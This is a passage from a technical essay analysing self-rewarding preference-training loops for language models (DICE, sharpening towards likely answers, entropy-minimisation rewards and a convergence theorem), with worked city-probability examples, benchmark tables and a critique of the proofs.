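*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves the last formula for another purpose, trying different values of β without retraining. The method mixes the next-token scores of a reference model and an aligned model during generation, with a mixing weight λ that corresponds to t + 1. Neither paper connects the formula to a self-ranked loop, but the connection follows from the definitions alone.

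He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use a similar update in a loop with new outside labels in every round. After each DPO update, they repeat a fraction m of the latest change in log-probabilities, a technique known in optimisation theory as momentum. With m = 1, this extra step is identical to the exact DICE update, but DICE has only the repeated step and no new labels to correct errors. In the error bound they prove, one term shrinks in proportion to 1 − m, while the term for errors from limited data grows as 1/(1 − m). Momentum therefore speeds up learning but also magnifies mistakes in the labels, and the bound becomes useless as m approaches 1.

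### A wrong ranking stays wrong

Take the Australian example again and suppose that the first DPO training went slightly wrong, through noisy labels or bad generalisation from other prompts. It left Sydney at 50%, lowered Canberra from 30% to 24% and raised Melbourne from 20% to 26%. The ratios are 1 for Sydney, 0.8 for Canberra and 1.3 for Melbourne, and each exact round multiplies by them again:

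| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After the first DPO training | 50% | 24% | 26% |
| DICE round 1 | 49% | 19% | 33% |
| Round 2 | 46% | 14% | 40% |
| Round 3 | 42% | 10% | 48% |
| Round 5 | 32% | 5% | 63% |
| Round 10 | 12% | 1% | 87% |

Melbourne overtakes Sydney in the third round and then dominates, while Canberra, the right answer, almost disappears. The implicit reward's ranking of the three cities never changes, so more rounds cannot correct it.

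The loop ends at the response whose probability the first DPO training raised by the largest factor. A loop that rewards log-probability would instead end at the most probable response, which may be different. If the first training had raised Canberra's probability by the largest factor, the same loop would have made Canberra more probable than Sydney.

The starting probability doesn't matter in the long run either, as long as it isn't zero. If a nonsensical response started at one in a billion and the first training raised its probability fivefold, exact updates would make it more likely than Melbourne in round 14. But a real loop with 16 samples per prompt would almost certainly not draw it in the early rounds, so limited sampling can protect a policy from errors about rare responses, though not from an error about Melbourne.

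Chen and colleagues compared the implicit reward's rankings with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses, and the rankings agreed on 69.8% of the pairs. If GPT-4o's rankings are treated as correct, exact updates would push the policy the wrong way on about three pairs in ten.

### Hard labels break the formula

DICE does not use soft labels. The best response always beats the worst. For a pair in which one response wins a fraction q of the comparisons, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the gap in implicit reward at which the DPO loss is lowest:

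$$u^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With β = 1, Melbourne's score at the start of the loop is 0.49 higher than Canberra's. With soft labels, Melbourne would win 62% of the comparisons, and the formula turns 62% back into a gap of 0.49. Hard labels make the gap infinite, as in datasets with one label per pair, even if the scores differ by only 0.0001.

Pairing only the highest- and lowest-reward responses distorts training further. Nearly every set of 16 responses drawn from the DPO-trained policy contains all three cities, so the pair is nearly always Melbourne over Canberra, which leaves Sydney out. In about 1% of sets Canberra is missing, and the pair is Melbourne over Sydney. With hard labels and unlimited data, those few sets are enough for an exact update to put all the probability on Melbourne after a single round.

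The actual models changed less drastically because training stopped early. Each round was 300 gradient steps on 9,600 pairs, a single pass through the data. In the example, hard labels still favour Melbourne and push Canberra down, but how far depends on when training stops.

Early stopping also affects the score used in the second round. That score compares π₁ with π₀, so it reflects everything those 300 steps did to the network, including changes the labels did not require. This makes no difference in the exact version with soft labels, because every round makes the same change as the first.

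The gains do not seem to come from the infinite optimum. Chen and colleagues also trained Zephyr on the first-round data with IPO, whose loss aims at a finite gap, and reached 18.51%, compared with 19.03% for DPO. Other self-labelling methods try to limit the damage from doubtful labels. *DeDPO* (2026), which concerns image generators, rounds its implicit-reward predictions to hard labels but skips pairs with predictions close to 50%. *Spread Preference Annotation* (2024) refines possibly wrong labels during training.

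### Did DICE just take a bigger step?

If the first round of DPO changed the model too little, moving further along the line would help, and DICE would be a compute-intensive way of lowering β. This happens with some models. Zheng and colleagues extrapolate the weights without further training, taking the difference between the aligned and supervised models and adding a multiple of it to the aligned model. For small changes, log-probabilities are roughly linear in the weights, so this approximates the straight line. Extrapolation raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 score of a model trained on 20% of UltraFeedback from 12.9% to 21.3%, while DPO on the full dataset reached only 17.3%. Liu and colleagues likewise found that β was too large for a summarisation model, and retraining with smaller values confirmed this.

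DICE, however, started from Zephyr-7B-beta, and several experiments pushed that same model further along its line or close to it:

| Change to Zephyr-7B-beta | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weight extrapolation (Zheng and colleagues) | 13.2% | 14.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the implicit reward (Chen and colleagues) | 12.69% | 13.32% |
| One DICE round without length penalty or replay | 12.69% | 13.32% |
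| One DICE round with length penalty only | 12.69% | 18.88% |
| One DICE round with replay only | 12.69% | 15.92% |
| One DICE round with both | 12.69% | 19.03% |

The reinforcement learning run is the most direct test. It maximises the implicit reward minus a KL penalty, with no hard labels, so its optimum lies exactly on the line. It gained 0.63 points, although Chen and colleagues say that more tuning might have helped. Liu and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 2 on Zephyr and scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions graded by GPT-4. The exact first round of DICE corresponds to λ = 2, but the unmodified model, at λ = 1, already scored about as well as any other setting.

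Each of these tests has gaps. For instance, Zheng and colleagues extrapolated by at most half a step, whereas the exact first round takes a full step. Still, all the tests suggest that a bigger step gained Zephyr less than a point, while the first round of DICE gained more than six.

### Length and replay

Most of the first-round gain came with the length penalty. The raw win rate also rose, from 15.37% to 19.31%, while the average response shrank from 2,570 to 2,109 characters, so the gain isn't just a result of the metric's adjustment for length. Brevity alone doesn't explain it either, because doubling the penalty coefficient α cut responses to 876 characters and the length-controlled win rate fell to 14.40%.

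Where the length penalty is applied also matters. Chen and colleagues tried an existing method that adds the penalty to the DPO loss and leaves the pairs unchanged. At the stronger of two settings, responses averaged 2,030 characters, close to DICE's 2,109, but the length-controlled win rate was 16.03%, compared with 18.88% for DICE. A plausible reason is that when winners are a thousand characters longer than losers, the model most easily learns to write more, whereas with pairs of equal average length it can learn from the other differences. Zheng and colleagues saw the same length bias without any new pairs, when a small extrapolation of a model trained on 40% of UltraFeedback made its outputs much longer.

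The length penalty adds a small amount of outside information. Nothing in the loop could have revealed that the implicit reward scores long answers too highly, but the researchers knew this and added a penalty to the score to correct for it. Under exact updates, the correction would also persist, because the next round's score includes the change made in this round.

The evidence for replay is weaker. In the first Zephyr round, it added 2.6 points without the length penalty and 0.15 with it. Replay may matter more in later rounds. Over two rounds without replay, Zephyr's best score was 18.88%, which it had already reached in the first, so the second apparently added nothing. With half the pairs replayed, it reached 20.71% in the second round. Llama did best with 10% replayed, scoring 27.55% against 26.93% without replay. On Arena-Hard, Llama scored 39.1% with or without replay, and the difference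 for Zephyr was smaller than the margin of error. Chen and colleagues think Llama needs less replay because its own responses are better.

### Fresh responses, better labels or generalisation

Under exact updates, DICE should do no better than a second DPO run on the original pairs with π₀ as the new reference, because both would apply the same reward a second time and arrive at the same policy. But Zephyr reached 13.40% after the second DPO run and 18.88% after DICE without replay. Both runs used the same starting model, number of training pairs and number of steps, and both datasets were nearly balanced in length. So the advantage must come from the new pairs, through some effect that the exact analysis leaves out.

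One candidate is on-policy sampling. Chen and colleagues argue that if the policy gives high probability to a bad response that is missing from a fixed dataset, training never lowers that probability, whereas fresh sampling will find the response. Their argument depends on the labels following the true reward. In the Australian example, however, the loop constantly samples Melbourne and labels it the preferred response.

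The ranking matters as well as the sampling. The prompted judge in the first table also ranked fresh responses, using a score from 0 to 5, but gained much less than DICE for Zephyr. The two methods tied on raw win rate in the first round, at 17.81% for the judge and 17.67% for DICE, so the difference was in response length. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) changed only the source of the ranking. They trained Gemma-2B to 10.09% with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two more rounds on other prompts. Ranking by the implicit reward raised the result to 11.13%, while an explicit reward model trained on the same data raised it to 13.86%.

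That seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that the implicit reward ranked responses better. It agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 test pairs, compared with 62.4% for an explicit model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 pairs. With so few test pairs, the second difference could easily be chance. The choice of prompts may explain much of the rest. DICE reuses prompts from the original DPO training, and Lin and colleagues found that the two kinds of reward model are about equally accurate on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of their comparisons.

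The last candidate is generalisation across prompts. The exact formula treats every prompt separately, so it amplifies each correct ranking and each mistake, whereas a network shares its parameters across prompts. Suppose there are ten prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and the implicit reward ranks seven pairs correctly and three wrongly. Exact updates would improve seven answers and worsen three. Now suppose a training round can adjust only one shared parameter, a general leaning towards the kind of response that is better in all ten cases. Because 70% of the labels are right, the loss is lowest when this leaning grows by log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 in implicit reward, and it grows on all ten prompts, including the three with wrong labels. The loop would then correct some of the first training's mistakes without any new information, by extending to other prompts what the network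 had already got right on most of them.

This works only if the mistakes are scattered. A systematic error, such as a bias toward long answers, is also shared across prompts, and another round would make it worse. That would fit the large effect of the length penalty, but the ablations don't separate generalisation from fresh sampling. A useful control would train on the same fresh, length-balanced pairs with the winner chosen at random. If most of the gain remained, the implicit reward would explain little of it.

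## Sharpening towards the model's own most likely answers

DICE relies on an earlier round of preference training to rank responses. A loop that ranks them by log π(y|x), the log-probability the model gives them, needs no such training. Huang and colleagues use the term *sharpening* for any process that moves probability towards the responses with the highest self-reward. In their theorems, the self-reward is the starting model's log-probability, so a fully sharpened policy always gives the starting model's most likely response.

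### Storing the result of a search

Scoring a given response is easy, but finding the one with the highest score is hard. The usual shortcut is greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step and can miss the highest-scoring response. Suppose a model starts its response with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes" it chooses evenly among three endings, so each response has a probability of 20%. After "No" it picks one ending 90% of the time, so that response has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding starts with "Yes" and therefore returns one of the 20% responses.

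To prove that finding the mode is NP-hard, Huang and colleagues construct models whose mode solves max-cut, a known hard problem. Max-cut is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Tokens in the response assign each point to a group, and a later token is more probable when more links run between the groups. Anyone who could quickly find the mode of every such model could also solve max-cut quickly.

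Training can do the search in advance. One draws many responses to each training prompt, keeps the most probable, and trains the policy to produce it directly. It is enough for the policy to give that response more than half the probability. Greedy decoding then finds it, because each of its tokens must also have more than half the probability at its step.

Huang and colleagues prove that certain algorithms can concentrate a policy on its most likely responses. They assume that more likely responses are also better, and they test this assumption by experiment.

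### Raising the policy to a power

Putting the reward log π into the reweighting formula gives the exact update in one line:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right) = \pi(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) point out that the resulting distribution is also the target of *power sampling*, which draws sharper responses from a model without training it.

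Lowering the sampling temperature has a different effect because it raises each next-token distribution to a power separately. In the yes/no example, squaring the token probabilities increases "Yes" from 60% to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses lowers it to 48%, since the model divides that 60% among three endings. Tomihari and Sato prove that the difference depends on how widely the continuations of each token spread, which can't be determined from the next-token probabilities alone.

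If the reward stays fixed at the starting model's log-probability and only the reference policy changes, the exponent after T rounds is 1 + T/β. If each round recomputes the reward from the current policy, as in the loop for which Fu and colleagues prove a many-round theorem, the exponent is (1 + 1/β)^T. Both loops follow the same path, but the second moves along it faster. After four rounds with β = 1, the exponent is 5 in the first loop and 16 in the second.

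Now suppose the starting policy gives Sydney 40%, Canberra 35% and Melbourne 25%, and let each round recompute the reward with β = 1:

| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Round 1 | 46.4% | 35.5% | 18.1% |
| Round 2 | 57.5% | 33.7% | 8.8% |
| Round 3 | 73.2% | 25.1% | 1.7% |
| Round 4 | 89.4% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Round 5 | 98.6% | 1.4% | 0.0% |

Accuracy rises by half a point and then falls towards zero. Canberra's share rises at first because Melbourne loses 6.9 points and Sydney gains only 6.4 of those. So a small improvement after one round does not show that the model's most likely answer is right.

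Tomihari and Sato give a general formula for the turning point. Let π_α be the starting policy π₀ raised to the power α and rescaled, and let r* be the true reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\alpha}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\alpha}\big(r^*(x,y),\, \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$$

Further sharpening helps as long as this covariance is positive. With a single correct answer, it is positive when that answer's log-probability is above the policy's current average. The average log-probability initially corresponds to a probability of 33.9%, and Canberra has 35%, so Canberra rises. After one round, the average corresponds to 35.6% and Canberra has 35.5%, so Canberra starts to fall. In the earlier example, Canberra started at 30%, below the threshold of 35.7%, so it fell from the beginning.

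Sharpening can also go wrong when the right answer is the most common one, because log π scores each wording separately. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 60% of the time, split equally among three wordings, and a wrong answer 40% of the time, always in the same wording. The wrong answer is then the most likely single response, so one round of sharpening with β = 1 lowers accuracy from 60% to 43%, and a second lowers it to 16%. Majority voting over final answers would pick the right one. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) addresses the same problem by grouping responses by meaning before measuring the model's uncertainty.

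### Two algorithms and what they cost

Huang and colleagues analyse two ways to approximate the exact result from samples. *Best-of-N fine-tuning* draws N responses to each prompt from the starting policy π₀, keeps the one with the highest log-probability, and fine-tunes on it as if it were a human demonstration. The alternative is a regression that resembles DPO. It draws two responses y and y′ per prompt and minimises

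$$\Big(\big[r_{\mathrm{imp}}(y)-r_{\mathrm{imp}}(y')\big]-\big[r_{\mathrm{self}}(y)-r_{\mathrm{self}}(y')\big]\Big)^2$$

added up over all pairs. Here r_imp is the implicit reward of the new policy π, with π₀ as its reference, and r_self is the log-probability under π₀. The regression fits the gap in implicit reward to the gap in self-reward. Its target is therefore finite, so it avoids the infinite gaps that hard labels cause in DPO.

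The cost of both depends on the *coverage coefficient*:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

Here y*(x) is the mode, the model's most likely response to prompt x. Drawing a response of probability p takes 1/p samples on average, so C_cov is the average number of samples needed to draw the mode, whether or not the mode is correct. A minority of prompts where the mode has low probability can dominate this average. If the mode has a probability of 50% on half the prompts and 0.1% on the other half, C_cov is 501.

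The aim is a policy that gives the mode at least 1 − δ of the probability on all but a fraction ε of prompts. For best-of-N fine-tuning, the total number of sampled responses that suffices is

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\epsilon^2}\right)$$

where |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from and ρ is the allowed chance of failure. Much of this follows from an elementary fact about averages, which is that the mode can be rarer than ε/C_cov on at most a fraction ε of prompts. With C_cov = 10 and ε = 0.1, the mode has a probability of at least 1% on 90% of prompts, and 230 samples find such a mode about nine times in ten. The remaining factors count how many prompts the policy needs in order to generalise.

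Huang and colleagues also prove that, for some classes of models, any algorithm that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs at least on the order of C_cov log|Π|/ε² samples, up to a logarithmic factor, even to raise the probability of the most likely response above one half. In the worst case, therefore, no such algorithm can improve much on best-of-N fine-tuning, as long as the number of samples per prompt is fixed.

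Letting the number of samples vary saves a factor of 1/ε. The algorithm stops sampling once any response more probable than the best so far would almost certainly have appeared already. If the best so far has probability 50% and δ = 0.1, it can stop after six samples.

The regression needs the mode to be at least 1 + γ times as probable as any other response, where γ is the *margin*. Near-ties are a problem because the reward gap between the top two responses is tiny. In the Sydney example γ is 0.14, and a single exact update raises Sydney's probability to 90% only if β is about 0.065. Best-of-N fine-tuning avoids this problem because it keeps the more probable response however small the difference.

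The regression can, however, use *exploration*. The XPO algorithm adds a bonus to the objective that encourages the policy to try responses it would seldom sample. The number of samples needed then depends on the sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC), which measures how hard the policy class is to explore, rather than on C_cov. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which holds for worst-case classes. In a favourable class, one can infer the scores of other responses from those of the sampled ones. For instance, if d known features of a response determine its log-probability up to a constant, the SEC grows roughly in proportion to d, while C_cov can grow exponentially in d.

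The table leaves out logarithms and the size of the policy class, and assumes a unique mode:

| Method | Samples grow with | Conditions besides realizability |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, fixed N | C_cov/(δε²) | None |
| Best-of-N, variable N | C_cov/(δε) | None |
| Regression | C_conc/(γ²δ²ε²) | Margin; no policy in the class strays too far from π₀, as measured by C_conc, which is at least C_cov |
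| Regression with exploration | SEC/(γ²δ²ε²) | Margin; bounded log-probabilities |

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their example with d features is stylised, because someone who knew the model's parameters could sharpen it by rescaling them.

Realizability is also a substantial condition. Huang and colleagues construct a model with two-token responses in which two possible first tokens have the same features, so every policy in the class must give them equal probability. The model's most likely response begins with one of these tokens, so its probability can never exceed one half, however much data and computing power training uses.

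### Are likelier responses better?

Huang and colleagues tested the assumption on seven models, including four from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. The six tasks were GSM8K, the harder MATH problems, ProntoQA logic puzzles, and university-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For each of 256 questions per task, they drew 50 responses and kept the one with the highest log-probability. For every model and task, this was more accurate than sampling a single response. The results were mixed when compared with greedy decoding, though every model gained on at least one task.

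Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew. With Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers attribute this to a weak model whose likelihoods were a poor guide to correctness. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the most likely responses were short and skipped the reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by the response's length, or taking a majority vote over final answers, generally gave larger gains.

They then ran best-of-50 fine-tuning on four combinations of model and dataset that had looked promising. Compared with greedy decoding from the original model, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19.2% on MATH, 12.5% on ProntoQA and 1.8% on GSM8K, and Mistral-7B's rose by 8.9% on MATH. These are relative gains, not percentage points, and they come from the best checkpoint of each run, which biases them upward. Mistral's accuracy dropped sharply at the start of training and took about 90% of the gradient steps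 to recover.

Tomihari and Sato tested a stronger mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 500 MATH problems. They drew power samples with an exponent of 4, then fine-tuned the model on power samples for 500 other problems. The self-reward here is the average log-probability per token under the original model.

| | Accuracy | Self-reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary sampling | 50.8% | −0.316 |
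| Original model, temperature 0.25 | 68.3% | −0.061 |
| Original model, power sampling | 71.4% | −0.077 |
| Fine-tuned model, ordinary sampling | 64.3% | −0.089 |
| Fine-tuned model, temperature 0.25 | 72.2% | −0.043 |

Lowering the temperature gave most of the gain without any training. The fine-tuned model with ordinary sampling was still four points behind the original model at low temperature. Comparing it only with the original model under ordinary sampling would have made the training look much more valuable than it was. As a control, Tomihari and Sato applied power sampling to a network with random weights. Its self-reward rose from −13.4 to −12.4, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

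These experiments probably stop far short of the mode that the theorems describe. The highest average self-reward in Tomihari and Sato's results, found by picking the most likely of several samples, is −0.034 per token, so a 300-token solution would have a probability of about one in 27,000. If the mode is not much more probable than that, 50 samples will almost never include it. Yet in most of Huang and colleagues' tests, the gains levelled off after 10 or 20 samples. The benefit therefore seems likely to come from choosing somewhat more likely responses, and these experiments provide little evidence about whether the most likely response is any good.

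### Entropy as the only reward

Entropy is the average of −log π over a policy's own responses, so lowering it concentrates the policy's probability on fewer responses. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, 2025) trained models to lower their entropy on unlabelled problems, either directly, by fine-tuning on their own outputs, or through reinforcement learning with negative entropy as the only reward. They report that on Qwen-7B, the reinforcement learning version matched or beat standard methods trained on 60,000 labelled examples.

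Maximising negative entropy means maximising the average of log π under the current policy, whereas Huang and colleagues use the fixed score log π₀. With small exact steps, maximising negative entropy follows the same path as the power update. But any policy that always gives the same response has zero entropy, whether that response is "Canberra", "Sydney" or a row of commas. The objective has the same value for each of these policies as for one that always gives the starting model's most likely response, so the outcome depends on how training moves away from the starting point.

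Other early results were positive. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains across several model families on five benchmarks, including GSM8K and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. Some of the largest gains were for Qwen's mathematics models, which had scored near zero at first because they often failed to follow the instructions. These gains may reflect better formatting more than better reasoning. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports results comparable to large-scale reinforcement learning after a few training steps on a single unlabelled example. One example can hardly teach a model mathematics, so this result fits the idea that training makes existing abilities easier to use.

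The reward is also easy to exploit. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH with an entropy reward, and the model soon produced the same character for every prompt. Repetition makes the next token easy to predict, so it lowers the average entropy per token. The paper instead uses *self-certainty*, a confidence score that measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform.

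*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five. Rewarding the raw probability of a response made the answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewards based on average entropy or average log-probability led to repetition. Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated more slowly, but even the most stable majority-voting settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

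Training the model on 25 problems one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward, changed the correctness of the greedy answer in only three cases, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already had.

### Why long training collapses

Exact sharpening does not explain a collapse across a whole benchmark. Majority voting, for example, rewards every response that agrees with the most common answer. Each exact update makes that answer more common, so it remains the most common one. The model would converge to its original majority answer on every problem, and its overall accuracy would level off at the starting model's majority-vote accuracy, which is often higher than its single-sample accuracy.

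*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that majority-vote labels became steadily less accurate during training, before performance dropped sharply. Training stayed stable when the researchers removed the wrong labels, but this requires outside information about which labels are wrong.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes the collapse to parameters that many problems share. He and colleagues had found that training was stable with up to 128 problems but went wrong with 512 or more. In Ding's model, each problem has two possible answers, and its preference between them is the sum of a parameter of its own and a shared parameter with weight λ. With N problems, each problem's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training signal, so a single problem takes longer to settle when N is large. The shared parameter collects the signal from all of them. A small accidental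 lean towards one answer therefore grows at a rate that does not depend on N, and with enough problems it has time to overturn the others' answers before they settle. The critical number of problems is roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\lambda^2\, G}$$

where s is the size of the initial lean and G falls as the model's starting confidence rises. With three samples per problem, λ = 0.1 and s = 0.01, N_c is about 660 if each problem's preferred answer starts at 60%, and about 18,000 if it starts at 75%. Above 79%, the lean shrinks from the start, and the model predicts no collapse for any N.

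Ding tested the mechanism by training a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, on majority-vote rewards. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But the theory's forecasts for individual runs, made from the network's initial state, were right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse. This is partly because the way problems influence one another changes during training.

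Training on one problem can also improve the model's answers to others. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on six problems for which the response with the highest reward was usually wrong. Training reinforced those errors, but the model's greedy answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right.

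## The convergence theorem for repeated self-rewarding

Sharpening takes many samples when the starting model spreads its probability widely, because its most likely response then seldom turns up. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu and colleagues claim that repetition removes this difficulty because the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. That would explain why self-rewarding succeeds, but their mathematics supports a much weaker conclusion.

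### The loop and its three quantities

Each round samples n prompts and uses the current policy to generate two responses to each. It then fits the gap in implicit reward to the gap in log-probability, using the regression that Huang and colleagues analysed for a single round. The current policy is both the reference and the source of the reward.

On prompt x, let p_t(x) be the probability that the policy π_t gives to its mode, and q_t(x) the probability of the runner-up, its second most likely response. The theorem depends on three quantities:

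$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{p_t(x)}\right], \qquad c = \min_{x,\,t}\, p_t(x), \qquad \gamma = \min_{x,\,t}\, \log\frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}$$

The *condition number* κ_t is the mean inverse probability of the mode. For the starting policy, it equals Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient. The *minimum confidence* c is the lowest probability of any mode, and the *margin* γ is the smallest lead of any mode over its runner-up, both taken over all prompts and all rounds from 0 to T.

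Suppose that the two most likely responses have probabilities of 50% and 30% on half the prompts, and 2% and 1.9% on the other half. Then κ₀ is the average of 2 and 50, which is 26. If later rounds only widen the top response's lead on each prompt, c is 0.02 and γ is log(2/1.9) ≈ 0.05. One unusual prompt barely changes κ₀ but can make c or γ tiny. Fu and colleagues assume that every prompt has a single most likely response, which rules out exact ties but not near-ties.

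### The two bounds

The first result concerns a single round. For some set of policies Π, any algorithm that makes n queries to the starting model must fail at a rate of at least

$$\mathbb{P}_x\big[p_1(x)\le \tfrac12\big] \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where the symbol ≳ hides constants and logarithms. The proof constructs a starting model that is hard to sharpen. On most prompts it gives one response with certainty, so samples there are useless. On each of the others it has M possible responses, and a hidden favourite is about twice as likely as any other. With M = 100, the favourite has 2% and the others just under 1%, so drawing the favourite takes 50 samples on average. If 1,000 such prompts share 16% of the prompt distribution, it takes about 300,000 samples to get 50 draws for each of them.

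The second result covers T rounds. If β is at most of the order of 1/√n, then with high probability

$$\mathbb{P}_x\big[p_T(x)\le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}\left[\sqrt{\frac{1}{c}} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{s^{\,T-1}}\right], \qquad s = \sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

The left side is the fraction of prompts on which the final policy assigns probability at most 1 − δ to its own mode. The factor in front shrinks as the number of pairs per round grows. The first term in the bracket is constant across rounds, while the second contains the starting model's condition number and decays as T grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that after enough rounds only the first term matters, so the starting model no longer affects the bound.

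The bound is informative only with a lot of data. Suppose c = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and the closest contest is 40% against 35%, so that γ is about 0.13. Ignoring constants and logarithms, bringing the bound on the failure rate down to 10% then takes about 56 million pairs per round, even after infinitely many rounds.

### How the proof works

The proof first bounds the failure rate of one round. The performance gap is how far the new policy's responses fall below the old mode, on average, in log-probability under the old policy. Every response other than the old mode is at least γ below it, so the total probability the new policy gives to other responses is, on average over prompts, at most the gap divided by γ. That total is therefore δ or more on at most a fraction of prompts equal to the gap divided by γδ.

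Next, the proof bounds the gap. Training errors are small on average over responses drawn from the old policy, but the gap depends on the error at the mode, a response the old policy may rarely produce. Going from the average error to the error at the mode introduces a factor of up to √κ. The KL penalty adds β log κ to the bound, and the condition on β keeps this term small.

The last step converts the failure rate into a bound on the next condition number. If most prompts now have a confident mode, the average inverse probability cannot be large. This gives

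$$\kappa_t \le M_0 + K\sqrt{\kappa_{t-1}}, \qquad M_0 = 1+\frac1c$$

where K collects the sampling error and the penalty. A square root grows slowly, so repeated use of the inequality pulls any large starting value towards a fixed point U. Fu and colleagues call this self-correction. The contraction rate in the proof also depends on γ, δ and a logarithm, which the theorem leaves out of the exponential. With plenty of data, the real decay is therefore slower than the formula suggests.

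### Confidence as the measure of success

Correct answers and human preferences appear nowhere in either bound, only the policy's confidence in its own favourite response.

κ₀ measures only how widely the starting model spreads its probability, though Fu and colleagues treat it as a measure of the model's quality. When the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 98%, κ on the Australian prompt is 1.02, close to the minimum of 1. A model that chooses evenly among a thousand good poems has a κ of 1,000. A model that puts all its probability on one response has a κ of exactly 1, so entropy collapse counts as complete success by this measure. The appendix gets the direction backwards when it describes runaway growth of κ as model collapse, in which a model becomes narrow and overconfident.

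Work on practical methods treats the same property as a fault. *CREAM* (Wang et al.) adds a regulariser to self-rewarding training to counter overconfident preference labels. It uses the consistency of rewards between rounds to identify more reliable data. Theory can also measure success by an outside standard. *A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) analyses models fine-tuned on their own outputs that pass a reward check, and bounds the expected reward.

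The lower bound has another problem. Its proof shows that the new policy often gives at most half its probability to the *starting* model's mode, but the last lines replace that mode with the new policy's own. This is invalid because the new policy gives its own mode at least as much probability as the starting model's mode, so the upper limit of one half may not hold. An algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same fixed response would never fail by the stated criterion, and would need no samples.

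With the starting model's mode restored, the lower bound is sound, but it contradicts the claim that repetition overcomes a poor start. The loop gets all its information about the starting model from the first round's samples. Later rounds sample from policies computed from those samples, so they add no information about the starting model's preferences. The whole loop therefore has only one round's worth of queries, and the lower bound applies however many rounds it runs. Later rounds can make the policy more confident, but they cannot recover the starting model's mode if the first round missed it.

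### Stability as an assumption

The theorem is supposed to show that the loop stays stable, meaning that κ does not grow out of control, but its assumption about c already implies this. Because c is a minimum over all rounds, assuming that c is 0.01 means that no policy in the loop ever gives a mode less than 1% probability, so κ_t ≤ 1/c = 100 in every round without any argument about contraction.

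The assumption would be harmless with exact updates, because each round would raise the probability of each prompt's most likely response and widen its lead. The constants c and γ would then be lowest at the start, where they could in principle be measured. But a round trained on limited samples might flatten the policy on some prompts or bring two responses close to a tie. A stability theorem needs to rule this out or limit how often it happens, whereas Fu and colleagues assume a limit in advance through their constants.

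The appendix at one point states an even stronger condition, that every response has probability at least c in every round. This can't hold for a realistic language model with a useful value of c. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses, so c could be at most about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. Sharpening also drives the probability of every response except the mode towards zero. The proof uses the condition only for the mode, so the weaker definition is enough.

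### What repetition adds to the bound

The minimum in c includes round 0, so no mode of the starting policy has a probability below c. The average inverse probability κ₀ is then at most 1/c, so the second term in the bracket is no larger than the first, even at T = 1. Running more rounds can therefore improve the bound by at most a factor of two.

The largest possible improvement occurs when every mode starts at the minimum. With c = 0.01, κ₀ = 100 and n = 10,000, the bracket takes these values:

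| Rounds | Constant term | Starting-model term | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
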